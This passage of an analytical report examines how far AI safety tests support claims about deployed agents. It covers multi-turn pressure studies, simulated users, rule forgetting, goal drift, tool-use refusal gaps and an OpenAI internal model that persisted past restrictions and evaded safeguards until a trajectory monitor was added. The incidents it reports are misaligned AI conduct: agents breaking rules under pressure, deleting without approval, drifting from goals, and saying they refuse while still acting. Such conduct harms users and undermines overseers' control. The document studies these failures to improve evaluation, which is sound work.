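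This evidence is limited because AI judges produced the scores, and because the realistic audits differed from the originals in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of bluntness or length. The realistic audits also drifted from their assigned scenarios, most of all for GPT-5.5, although its improvement persisted where the audit stayed on topic. Still, the results show that reading tests is not enough to rank them by harshness, because the same change made the audits harder for Sonnet 4.6 and easier for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the model most likely to comply with blunt harmful requests, but the subtler requests that replaced them did not have that effect on it, whereas Sonnet 4.6 gave in to the subtler ones.

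### How much one pass is worth

A tester can settle the question by measuring how often faulty and sound models fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* turns the two rates into a single measure, *per-trial discrimination*. Let q1 be the probability that one trial makes a faulty model fail, and q0 the probability that it makes a sound model fail. A faulty model then passes with probability 1 − q1 and a sound one with probability 1 − q0. The evidence from a pass, in bits, is

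|log₂((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))|

Each bit of evidence from a pass doubles the odds that the model is sound, as long as faulty models fail more often than sound ones. If a faulty model fails 90% of the time and a sound one 10%, a sound model is nine times as likely to pass, so a pass provides 3.17 bits. If both fail 90% of the time, a pass provides no evidence. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for a failure, using log₂(q1/q0).

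| Test | q1 | q0 | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, and sound models mostly pass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Harsh, and sound models mostly fail | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Harsh, and all models fail equally often | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| One ordinary prompt, rare fault | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 1 |

The rates are illustrative, not measured from real tests. One trial of any of the three harsh tests has a severity of 0.9, because severity depends only on q1. The tests differ on Mayo's other condition, that the result should fit the claim. Where q0 is 0.9, a sound model would pass only one time in ten, so a pass barely fits the claim that the model is sound. Per-trial discrimination covers both conditions in one number. It also shows why a high success rate for attackers is weak evidence of a red team's quality, since a method that breaks every model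 can't distinguish a good one from a bad one.

A harsh test that separates faulty models from sound ones well needs far fewer trials than ordinary prompts do. One trial of the test in the top row gives as much evidence as about 4,400 of the ordinary prompts in the bottom row. But the developer has to know both q1 and q0. Estimating q1 requires a positive control, a model known to have the fault, such as a copy of the agent trained to use stray passwords. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model known to be sound. If the developer can show only that q0 is below some value, using that value gives a cautious estimate of the evidence from a pass.

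Errors in these inputs usually favour the developer. If an expert tries 100 attacks, choosing each based on the result of the last, the attacks count as one trial, not 100. If the real agent recognises the test and behaves better than the control did, the true q1 is lower than the measured one, so the pass is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### When harsh and ordinary tests agree

Sheahan and Carroll, both at OpenAI, found that a harsh test and an ordinary one ranked models in almost the same order. For the ordinary test, they took 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had 15 models from four companies write new final replies, and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the harsh test, they used Anthropic researchers' existing Petri scores. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was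 0.973 (1 would mean identical order), and the two tests put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

This was surprising, because the tests have little in common. Petri's scenarios are synthetic, run over many turns and test for serious faults such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

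Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that models have a general safety trait that shapes both their everyday replies and their behaviour when the stakes are high. If so, inexpensive ordinary tests provide some evidence about rare serious faults. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common minor faults, such as invented facts, poor judgement about when to refuse and careless handling of instructions. In that case, both tests measure the same everyday quality, and their agreement provides no evidence about the serious faults that Petri was built to find.

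*Pressure Reveals Character* gives some support to a general trait. Across its 24 models, those that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, and a statistical analysis found one common factor behind much of the variation. Self-preservation was the main exception, because models with higher scores on it tended to score lower overall. Petri tests for self-preservation, so a good average could hide a bad result on a behaviour a tester cares about. The common factor also fits the cautious explanation, since general competence at following instructions would produce it too.

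There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.973 figure. Scores on both tests follow a similar trend by model release date, so part of the agreement may only reflect newer models doing better at everything. Sheahan and Carroll inferred the names of some Petri models from their release dates. They worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for deception or resisting oversight alone would better separate the explanations. The general trait would be more plausible if the rankings still agreed, but if the agreement disappeared, the match would have come from minor faults.

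Even perfect agreement would establish only an order. The best of 11 models could still use stray passwords.

### Which claim each test can support

Estimating a failure rate normally requires representative tests, but harsh tests could in principle set an upper limit on it. If an agent fails 1% of harsh tests, and harshness never makes any fault less likely, then it fails at most 1% of ordinary jobs. Sonnet 4.6's response to subtle requests shows that a developer can't assume harshness never makes a fault less likely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that OpenAI's own difficult test prompts predicted behaviour after release less well than replayed conversations did.

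To support a claim that a model lacks a particular fault, a harsh test aimed at that fault is usually the only practical option. Longer searches help. For example, when Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, and let it go back and try another approach, the worst attempt in each audit showed more concerning behaviour than their realistic audits did, although it looked less like real use. Misbehaviour found this way shows that the model is capable of it, but not that customers will ever see it. A search that finds nothing is evidence that the fault is absent only to the extent that the same method has caught the fault in models known to have it.

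Suppose the developer runs the 29 planted-password tests and the agent never logs in with a planted password. If each test would have caught a faulty copy of the agent one time in ten, the developer can claim with reasonable confidence that the agent leaves stray passwords alone in jobs like those. The tests don't measure how often the agent files an invoice under the wrong supplier.

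## Many turns of conversation and sustained pressure

In each of the developer's 29 planted-password tests, the agent gets one job, and nobody complains if it leaves the locked folder alone. In real use, a customer who needs a file from that folder probably would. She might write back that the files belong to her, that the auditor arrives at four and that her manager approved this last week. The agent then has to decide again, with her complaint and its own earlier replies in its context.

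A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so the same words can get a different answer as the tenth message than as the first. A request can also arrive in pieces. The customer asks for a summary of the supplier contracts, then for the prices alone, then for a copy to go to an outside consultant, and only the whole series shows that confidential prices are leaving the company. The agent's own concessions become part of the text it works from, so after skipping one approval because the customer was in a hurry, it may be more likely to skip the next. The company's instructions, now a few lines at the top of a long text, may have less influence than they did at the start. A customer can also respond to a refusal with a new reason, but test messages fixed in advance don't change in response to the model's replies.

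If the agent uses the password only after an exchange like this, no one-message test falls in the failure region. In the severity formula, f is then zero, so 1,000 such tests are no more likely to expose the failure than ten.

### Failure rates at different lengths

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) measures how often agents break rules as conversations get longer. It tests 13 models in 35 simulated work scenarios, in areas including finance, software operations and customer service. Each scenario has files, permissions, tools and rules, such as one requiring a manager's approval before confidential reports leave the company. A second model plays the user, who is either an honest employee or someone trying to get the agent to break a rule. The hostile user follows one of 22 strategies and writes each message after reading the agent's last reply. The runs average 14.7 turns.

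A hostile run counts as an unsafe completion if the agent takes the forbidden action or makes it possible. Software checks the record of tool calls, AI judges decide what the software can't, and people review the doubtful cases.

Asif and colleagues also capped the same scenarios at one, four and eight turns. The table gives unsafe completions as a percentage of hostile runs for six of the models. The last column is for a user who can't see the agent's replies.

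| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | User who can't see replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 37 |

The failure rate rose with conversation length for all 13 models. For GPT-4o, Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, the one-turn runs showed roughly a quarter to a third of the failures that appeared at full length. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6, the one-turn failure rate rounded to 0%. Apart from ties, the one-turn runs ranked all 13 models in the same order as the full-length runs. A developer who only wanted to pick the safest model could have used the one-turn test, but would have badly underestimated how often that model fails.

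These figures don't prove that models weaken as a conversation goes on. Fourteen of the 22 strategies build up in stages, and some begin with legitimate requests, so a run capped at one turn may end before the user has asked for anything forbidden. A one-message test misses the failure in either case, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix it.

A refusal that later gives way is better evidence of weakening. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of hostile runs, but in about a quarter of those it went on to do the forbidden thing. These runs account for 15 percentage points of its 22% unsafe completion rate. Mistral Large 3 usually failed without refusing first, and runs with an initial refusal account for only 12 points of its 58% rate. The corresponding figures for four of the stronger models can't be right. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is reported to have refused and then given way in 4% of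 hostile runs, but to have failed in only 2% overall.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, found a smaller rise, starting from conversations that already had several turns. In their main test, a simulated user has up to four turns to pressure an agent into crossing a boundary, such as closing a building permit while a fire-safety inspection is still pending. They ran 180 scenarios twice, with limits of four and ten turns, keeping the model and scoring criteria the same. Across five models, the agent behaved unsafely in 78 of the 180 runs with the four-turn limit (43.3%) and in 89 with the ten-turn limit (49.4%).

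The extra turns did not always make the results worse. Jia and colleagues report a significance level of 0.035 for the overall difference, which is possible only if 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went from unsafe to safe. The 6 probably reflect chance, since a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

More than half of the net rise in unsafe runs came from one kind of risk, errors that build up over many steps. Jia and colleagues included extra scenarios of this kind, and unsafe runs in them rose from 22 of 35 to 28 of 35. In scenarios about drifting away from the original goal, the number stayed at 22 of 35. Across the other 14 kinds of risk, the rate rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. If all 16 kinds counted equally, the overall rate would have risen from about 35% to about 40%.

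Many failures still appear in short conversations. Jia and colleagues traced 170 unsafe runs from their main test back to the first unsafe step, and in 93 of them the agent took that step within two turns. But these runs could last at most four turns, which left little room for late failures.

### Are more turns just more attempts?

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If that were the only difference, a developer could get the same evidence at much lower cost by sending more single messages.

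GPT-4o failed in 5% of one-turn runs and 22% of runs averaging 14.7 turns. The simplest version of this objection, which assumes an independent 5% chance of failure on every turn, would predict failure in about 53% of the longer runs. The turns are clearly not independent, and a model that handles a scenario well at first often continues to do so.

The last column of the table shows a more direct test, in which the simulated user kept sending messages but couldn't see the agent's replies, so it couldn't respond to a refusal. GPT-4o failed in 11% of these runs, half its rate with a user who reacted. All 13 models failed more often when the user reacted, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

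If both kinds of run were equally long, additional messages account for 6 percentage points of GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 22%, and the user's reactions account for the other 11. The split is closer to even for Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. So the objection is partly right, because extra messages raise the failure rate even when the user ignores the replies. But half or more of the rise comes from the user's reactions, which a batch of separate messages can't reproduce.

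The comparison is less reliable for the strongest models. The fourfold increase for Opus 4.6 was from 1% to 4%. If the study's roughly 2,500 runs were spread evenly over the 13 models, each model had about 190 runs, and that increase is a difference of about six runs.

Repeating a whole conversation also exposes more failures. Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and strategy up to ten times. GPT-4o failed at least once in 51% of the combinations, compared with 23% in a single run. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 18% and 5%. A developer who runs each combination once will therefore miss more than half of those in which these models would fail if tested up to ten times.

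Customers also get more attempts in longer conversations. Even if that were the only effect of length, an agent that fails on one message in 1,000 would fail in more than one conversation in 1,000. Evaluators therefore need to say whether a failure rate is per message or per conversation.

### Simulated users and AI judges

Both studies use a model to play the user and AI judges for at least some of the scoring, and their results differ sharply on which agents are safe. In BLINDSPOT, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 41% of hostile runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 7%. In Jia and colleagues' main test, Haiku 4.5 was one of the two safest of 12 models, with an unsafe rate below 10%, while Llama-3.3-70B was the worst, at more than 80%.

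The scenarios, instructions and simulated users all differed, so each ranking may be correct for its own conditions. But a developer choosing between these two models would make the opposite choice depending on which study they relied on. Neither study establishes how often these models would fail with real customers.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the judges. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their main judge and had people label 160 runs to check it. Two people who labelled the same run agreed 80% of the time. Where they agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same label in 109 of 128 cases (85%).

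*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to sort 1,000 finished agent runs into safe and unsafe. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but nearly a third of the runs it flagged were safe. If a model used as a judge makes errors at a constant rate, the difference between four-turn and ten-turn conversations will look smaller than it is. If it makes more errors on long transcripts, it could create a difference where there is none or hide a real one.

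BLINDSPOT depends less on AI judges, because software checks what the agent did. When Asif and colleagues scored runs from the agent's final response alone, they missed 22% of the unsafe completions. Software checks and AI judges together matched the final labels in 96% of cases. The final labels came from the same process with human review added, so the 96% isn't an independent measure of accuracy.

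### What OpenAI found in long conversations

OpenAI has seen the problem with real users. In August 2025, after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute mental-health crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. The effects of safety training, it warned, can weaken as a conversation grows. A user who brings up suicide early on might get the number of a crisis line, as intended, yet much later in the same exchange ChatGPT could produce a reply that its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI gave no failure rate, so the statement doesn't show how common this is. But it does confirm that a model that behaves well early in a conversation may not do so later.

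Two months later, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fall short of the company's desired behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

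OpenAI also added tests to the standard set it runs before releasing a model. One group covers conversations in which the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and another covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI's report on that model's tests, the test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns include bad replies from past models.

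Those bad replies make the test likely to expose a model that tends to continue in whatever direction a conversation has already taken, and the tester doesn't have to wait for the new model to make the first mistake. But the test can't measure how often the new model would get into such a conversation by itself. OpenAI describes these tests as close to a worst case and uses data from live use to measure how common the problems are.

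OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains on tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long single conversations, the model's score for safe replies rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. ChatGPT now also keeps short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs and uses them when a serious safety concern arises. On tests of risks that build up over separate conversations, performance with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

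OpenAI gives only the improvements, not the scores before and after. If the score is the share of safe replies, a 50% improvement is possible only from a starting score of two-thirds or lower, because a higher one would end up above 100%. The model would then have failed at least a third of those suicide and self-harm tests before the update. That doesn't contradict the earlier claim of 95% reliability, because the tests were different and the models may have been too. But it shows that a high score on one set of long conversations guarantees little about another set.

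### Real people in place of simulated ones

A simulated user can differ from real people in ways that more simulated conversations won't reveal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this using ten medical scenarios and 1,298 participants, who had to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

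When tested without the participants, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The 94.9% score is good evidence that the models could name the condition when given the whole case, but very weak evidence that a person who consults one will learn what is wrong. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations by hand. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Some participants may also have received good advice and not followed it, which no test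 of the model alone could detect.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simulated patients would have revealed the problem. Neither the simulated patients nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted the failures that occurred with human participants. A likely reason the simulations missed them is that a model playing a patient describes symptoms more completely and clearly than a worried person does. Asif and colleagues' honest employee may be unrealistic in a similar way, since it is instructed to communicate naturally and professionally, and to cooperate and suggest whom to ask if the agent needs approval.

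The trial has limits as evidence about safety tests. Its three models are now old, the participants worked through scenarios rather than their own illnesses, and it measured medical decisions rather than whether a model broke a rule. It shows that tests with simulated users can miss a large failure, but not that they always do.

Simulated users could also make a model look worse than it is. BLINDSPOT's hostile user pursues a forbidden goal for as long as the run allows, while many real customers would give up after one refusal. Others would continue far beyond 14.7 turns, as in the conversations that worried OpenAI. For ordinary chat, OpenAI researchers found that simulating more turns did not improve their forecasts of how a model would behave after release.

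Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before any public deployment in healthcare. The developer of the supplier agent could do something similar by paying people to play customers who want the locked folder opened, then comparing how often the agent gives in to them and to simulated customers. If the rates are close, thousands of inexpensive simulated conversations become much better evidence about real ones, at least for jobs where customers can argue with the agent, rather than ones where it works alone for six hours.

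## Long autonomous runs and unfamiliar tools

During the six-hour supplier job, nobody writes to the agent until it has finished. It may take 1,000 steps by itself, and it could delete an invoice at any of them. It also has tools that it didn't have when it refused the developer's 1,000 harmful test requests. A test can miss faults because of either difference.

### How risk adds up over steps

Suppose the agent has the same small chance p of a serious mistake at every step, and that mistakes are independent. The arithmetic behind the severity formula then applies to a run of n steps:

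chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, about 1% of 10-step runs contain a mistake, and so do 63% of 1,000-step runs.

Short tests can detect a fault like this. A thousand ten-step tests contain 10,000 steps, so the developer should expect about ten mistakes. If the tests show no mistakes, the per-step mistake rate p could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence, and at that rate 26% of 1,000-step jobs would go wrong. To show at the same confidence that fewer than 1% of those jobs would go wrong, the developer needs about 300,000 steps without a mistake, either as 30,000 ten-step tests or as 300 full-length jobs.

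The short tests can replace the long ones only if step 900 is as risky as step 9. This table compares four imaginary agents for which that may not be true:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | 10-step runs with a mistake | 100-step runs | 1,000-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 for the first 100 steps, then 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 in one job out of ten, 0 in the rest | 1% | 6.3% | 10% |
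| 0.001 for the first ten steps, then 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Ten-step tests can't distinguish these agents. The third agent might go wrong only in jobs with badly labelled folders, and the fourth might face its only risky decision at the start, when it chooses which files to change.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the chance of a violation is at least ε > 0 at every opportunity, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The steps need not be independent, because at most a share 1 − ε of runs get past the first opportunity without a violation, at most the same share of those get past the second, and so on.

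The proof needs a minimum risk that does not fade too quickly. If the chance of breaking a rule starts at 0.001 and halves at each opportunity, the total can never exceed 0.002, however long the run. The minimum must also apply in every run, so the proof does not cover the third agent in the table. Because n counts opportunities to break a rule rather than steps, an agent that reads 900 invoices and changes one file may have had only one opportunity.

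Evidence from long runs does not fit the simple formula, which assumes that each step adds an independent risk of failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls this independent compounding the textbook picture and contrasts it with Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, in some cases for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered. The breakdowns showed no clear link to how full the model's context was. This looks more like a few bad runs than a small risk spread evenly over all steps, so an average over short tests could overstate or understate the risk in long runs.

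### Forgotten rules

Rules given early in a job can lose their effect later. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios involving users who meant no harm. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent follows the rule. After some unrelated work, the user asks the agent to continue with the inbox but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent deletes emails without asking.

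Each scenario has four matched versions, and each model ran each one five times. In the hardest version, where the rule appeared only in a long earlier history, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. In the three versions that repeated the rule, shortened the history or did both, the rate was 1.0%. Four other large models broke the rule in 9% to 10% of runs in the hardest version, and two small models in 25% and 31%. Most tests state the rule in the same message as the task for convenience, and a test like that would have missed nearly all of these failures.

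Whether a rule is a requirement or a prohibition may also affect how well a model follows it in a long session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models, each a scripted web-application debugging session of 5 to 25 turns. Early on, the model read a policy file with three things it must do, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five it must not do, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results broke prohibitions more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, kept almost every rule at every length.

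Gamage found that failures were more common when the model's context held more text, and that the number of turns made almost no difference after accounting for the text. An agent that reads a long contract in its second step could therefore be as likely to fail as one that has worked for hours. Many safety rules are prohibitions, such as "leave locked folders alone", and a supervisor who checks only that the agent sends its hourly status report could miss when the agent stops following those rules.

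Gamage's rules concern formatting, which allowed exact scoring, but the size of the effect for real safety rules is untested. Companies usually train models to refuse to reveal passwords, but not to avoid bullet points. The model also read the rules from a file, and might have given them more weight if they had come from the operator.

Agents that fill their context window often compress their history into a summary. *The Horizon Gap* points to evidence that this compression can silently remove the rules the agent was following. The chance that the agent breaks a rule could then jump at a single step, and a test that ends before the first compression would miss that jump.

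### Drifting from a goal

An agent can also remember its instructions but gradually stop acting on them, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built an early test of it using a simulated investment fund. The model's instructions were either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received emails and news stories that pushed it towards the other goal but never told it to switch. The drift score compares the share of the budget it invested in line with its goal with and without this pressure, and runs from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the maximum).

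All four models drifted to some degree. With plain instructions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Emphatic instructions reduced drift substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models do much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with several later models, and all except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift in 30 steps. They then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying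 it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 stayed reliable across the other tests.

Drift also occurred without a weaker model. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

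The handover results come from one drifting GPT-4o-mini run, replayed with ten random variations, and a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room showed that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, they show how passing tests that begin from a fresh start can mislead. If a model never drifts in those tests, they don't measure whether it would continue drifting once drift had begun. In real use, it could reach that state through a rare mistake of its own or by taking over a job from another agent.

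To test how a model behaves late in a long run without repeating the earlier hours each time, a tester can save the state of a run at its fifth hour, or write a flawed history, and start the test there. OpenAI's tests of long conversations use the same method. None of these tests can show how often the model would reach that state by itself.

Pressure to break instructions may also matter more than the length of a run. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested whether three coding agents followed instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy or security. Pressure towards the competing value clearly increased violations, while the number of steps increased them much less consistently.

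### OpenAI's long-running model

The best-documented case of long runs exposing faults that tests missed is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which concerns an internal general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. In the incidents OpenAI describes, the model kept pursuing its objective after meeting a restriction, sometimes through steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

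OpenAI paused access and developed new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole trajectory instead of single actions, and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions. It then tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no further serious evasion of its safeguards.

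Persistence helps explain why the old tests missed the problem. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met such a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1% chance of working, a model that tries 200 times succeeds in 87% of runs. Tests written for models that give up also include few of the situations that come after the first obstacle. The share of tests in the failure region can therefore fall when the model changes, even though the tests stay the same.

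Tests that check one action at a time can also miss risks that come from combining actions. The supplier agent might copy a price list to a shared folder, which it is allowed to do, and later give an outside accountant access to that folder, which is fine as long as the price list isn't there. Each action passes when checked separately, so the formula for independent steps gives a risk of zero, even though the accountant can now see the price list.

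The new tests would probably catch a repeat of the same failures, because they put the model in situations that a real model handled badly. The version that OpenAI paused could serve as a positive control, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it fails the new tests. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the incidents behind the tests supplied training examples. If they did, a pass would be weaker evidence about incidents of other kinds. OpenAI says it combines tests with limited release and monitoring because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

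This account is self-reported, and OpenAI gives no number of sessions, incidents or tests, and no rate before or after the changes. It reports that improving the model's results on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in production. That would be good evidence that the tests matter, but OpenAI changed the training and the monitoring in the same period. The model also does not always repeat a misbehaviour, so an uneventful replay may be due to chance. OpenAI's admission that tests missed serious problems is more credible than its later reassurance, because a company has little reason to invent such an admission. This is one case at one company, so it doesn't show how often tests miss such problems.

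### How long tests and real runs last

OpenAI writes that a test should reflect the length of runs in real deployment, but most published safety tests for agents are short. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, three earlier collections of agent runs for safety testing average 5 to 6 turns and fewer than 800 tokens. Their own collection, which tests judges, not agents, averages 9 turns and about 4,000 tokens. Gamage's longest trials reached about 35,000 tokens.

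METR's task suite, the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do, also has few long tasks. METR is a research organisation that estimates the length of task an agent can complete, and only five of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. The suite measures ability rather than safety, and a developer who wanted to use it to watch for misbehaviour in long jobs would have very few suitable tasks.

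Most real use is also short, but a few runs last much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

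These numbers cover interactive sessions with one product, nearly all of them for software work, and they are eight months old. They also can't be compared with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, because those hours are the person's working time, not the model's. Anthropic adds that METR's tests involve no user who might interrupt and no real consequences.

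For a claim about the average rate of failure, the long tail might seem negligible, but a long run has more steps in which something can go wrong. People may also watch long and complex jobs less closely. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, some form of human involvement was present in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and in 67% of those on highly complex ones. Users with about 750 sessions behind them let Claude Code act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, though they also interrupted it more often. (Anthropic used Claude to classify the tool calls and could not see safeguards that its customers had built around the model.)

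So a sample of ordinary sessions would represent Claude Code's use well and still contain almost no long runs. A developer whose customers will run six-hour jobs has to include such jobs in testing deliberately, and can test only a few. Ten six-hour jobs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%, as the ten shared-folder tasks did. Starting tests from saved mid-job states allows many more trials of the stages that seem riskiest.

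### Refusing in chat and declining to act

The 1,000 refusals came from a chat test with no tools. A model without tools can only describe how to defraud a pensioner, while an agent could send a fraudulent letter. Several studies have given models the same harmful requests with and without tools.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful requests after people had reworded them, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

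*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison among the newer studies. It takes harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a published test set for agents, and changes only the setting, not the wording. In ordinary chat, the eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) refused between 73% and almost 100% of the requests. Instructions that described the model as an agent made little difference. When the relevant tools were visible but the model had to answer in words, refusals fell by 6 to 39 percentage points. When it had to use the tools, they fell by 16 to 84 points compared with chat. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate dropped from 94% to 10%.

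When the models had tools, their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful than in chat before the models refused it. A software check scored the runs with tools and an AI judge scored the chat replies, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) looked only at harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law that a model had refused in chat, and measured how often the same model produced an unsafe tool call for the matching request. The last column gives the results when the instructions included explicit safety reminders.

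| Model | Refused in chat | Refused in chat, then unsafe with tools | Same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

If the supplier agent resembled Qwen3-14B, about half of the developer's 1,000 refusals would turn into unsafe actions once it had tools. Llama-3.1-70B refused just as often in chat but carried over fewer than half as many, so the chat score doesn't predict the size of the gap between chat and tool use.

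These figures have two weaknesses. The versions with tools specified which ones to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. The models' tool calls were also never executed, so the study can't show whether a model would have noticed the harm after the first result and stopped.

A model can refuse in writing and still make a harmful tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), another study of open-weight models, reports that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same in larger commercial models. They tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs, most of them attempts to get the model to misuse sensitive data. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 also attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs in which it refused in words, and Claude did so in 7%. A grader who read only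 the final messages would have marked all of these runs as safe.

The comparison may exaggerate the contradiction, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal from the model's last message. A model that opened a patient file, realised what the user wanted and then declined would count as both refusing and acting, though it would still have opened the file.

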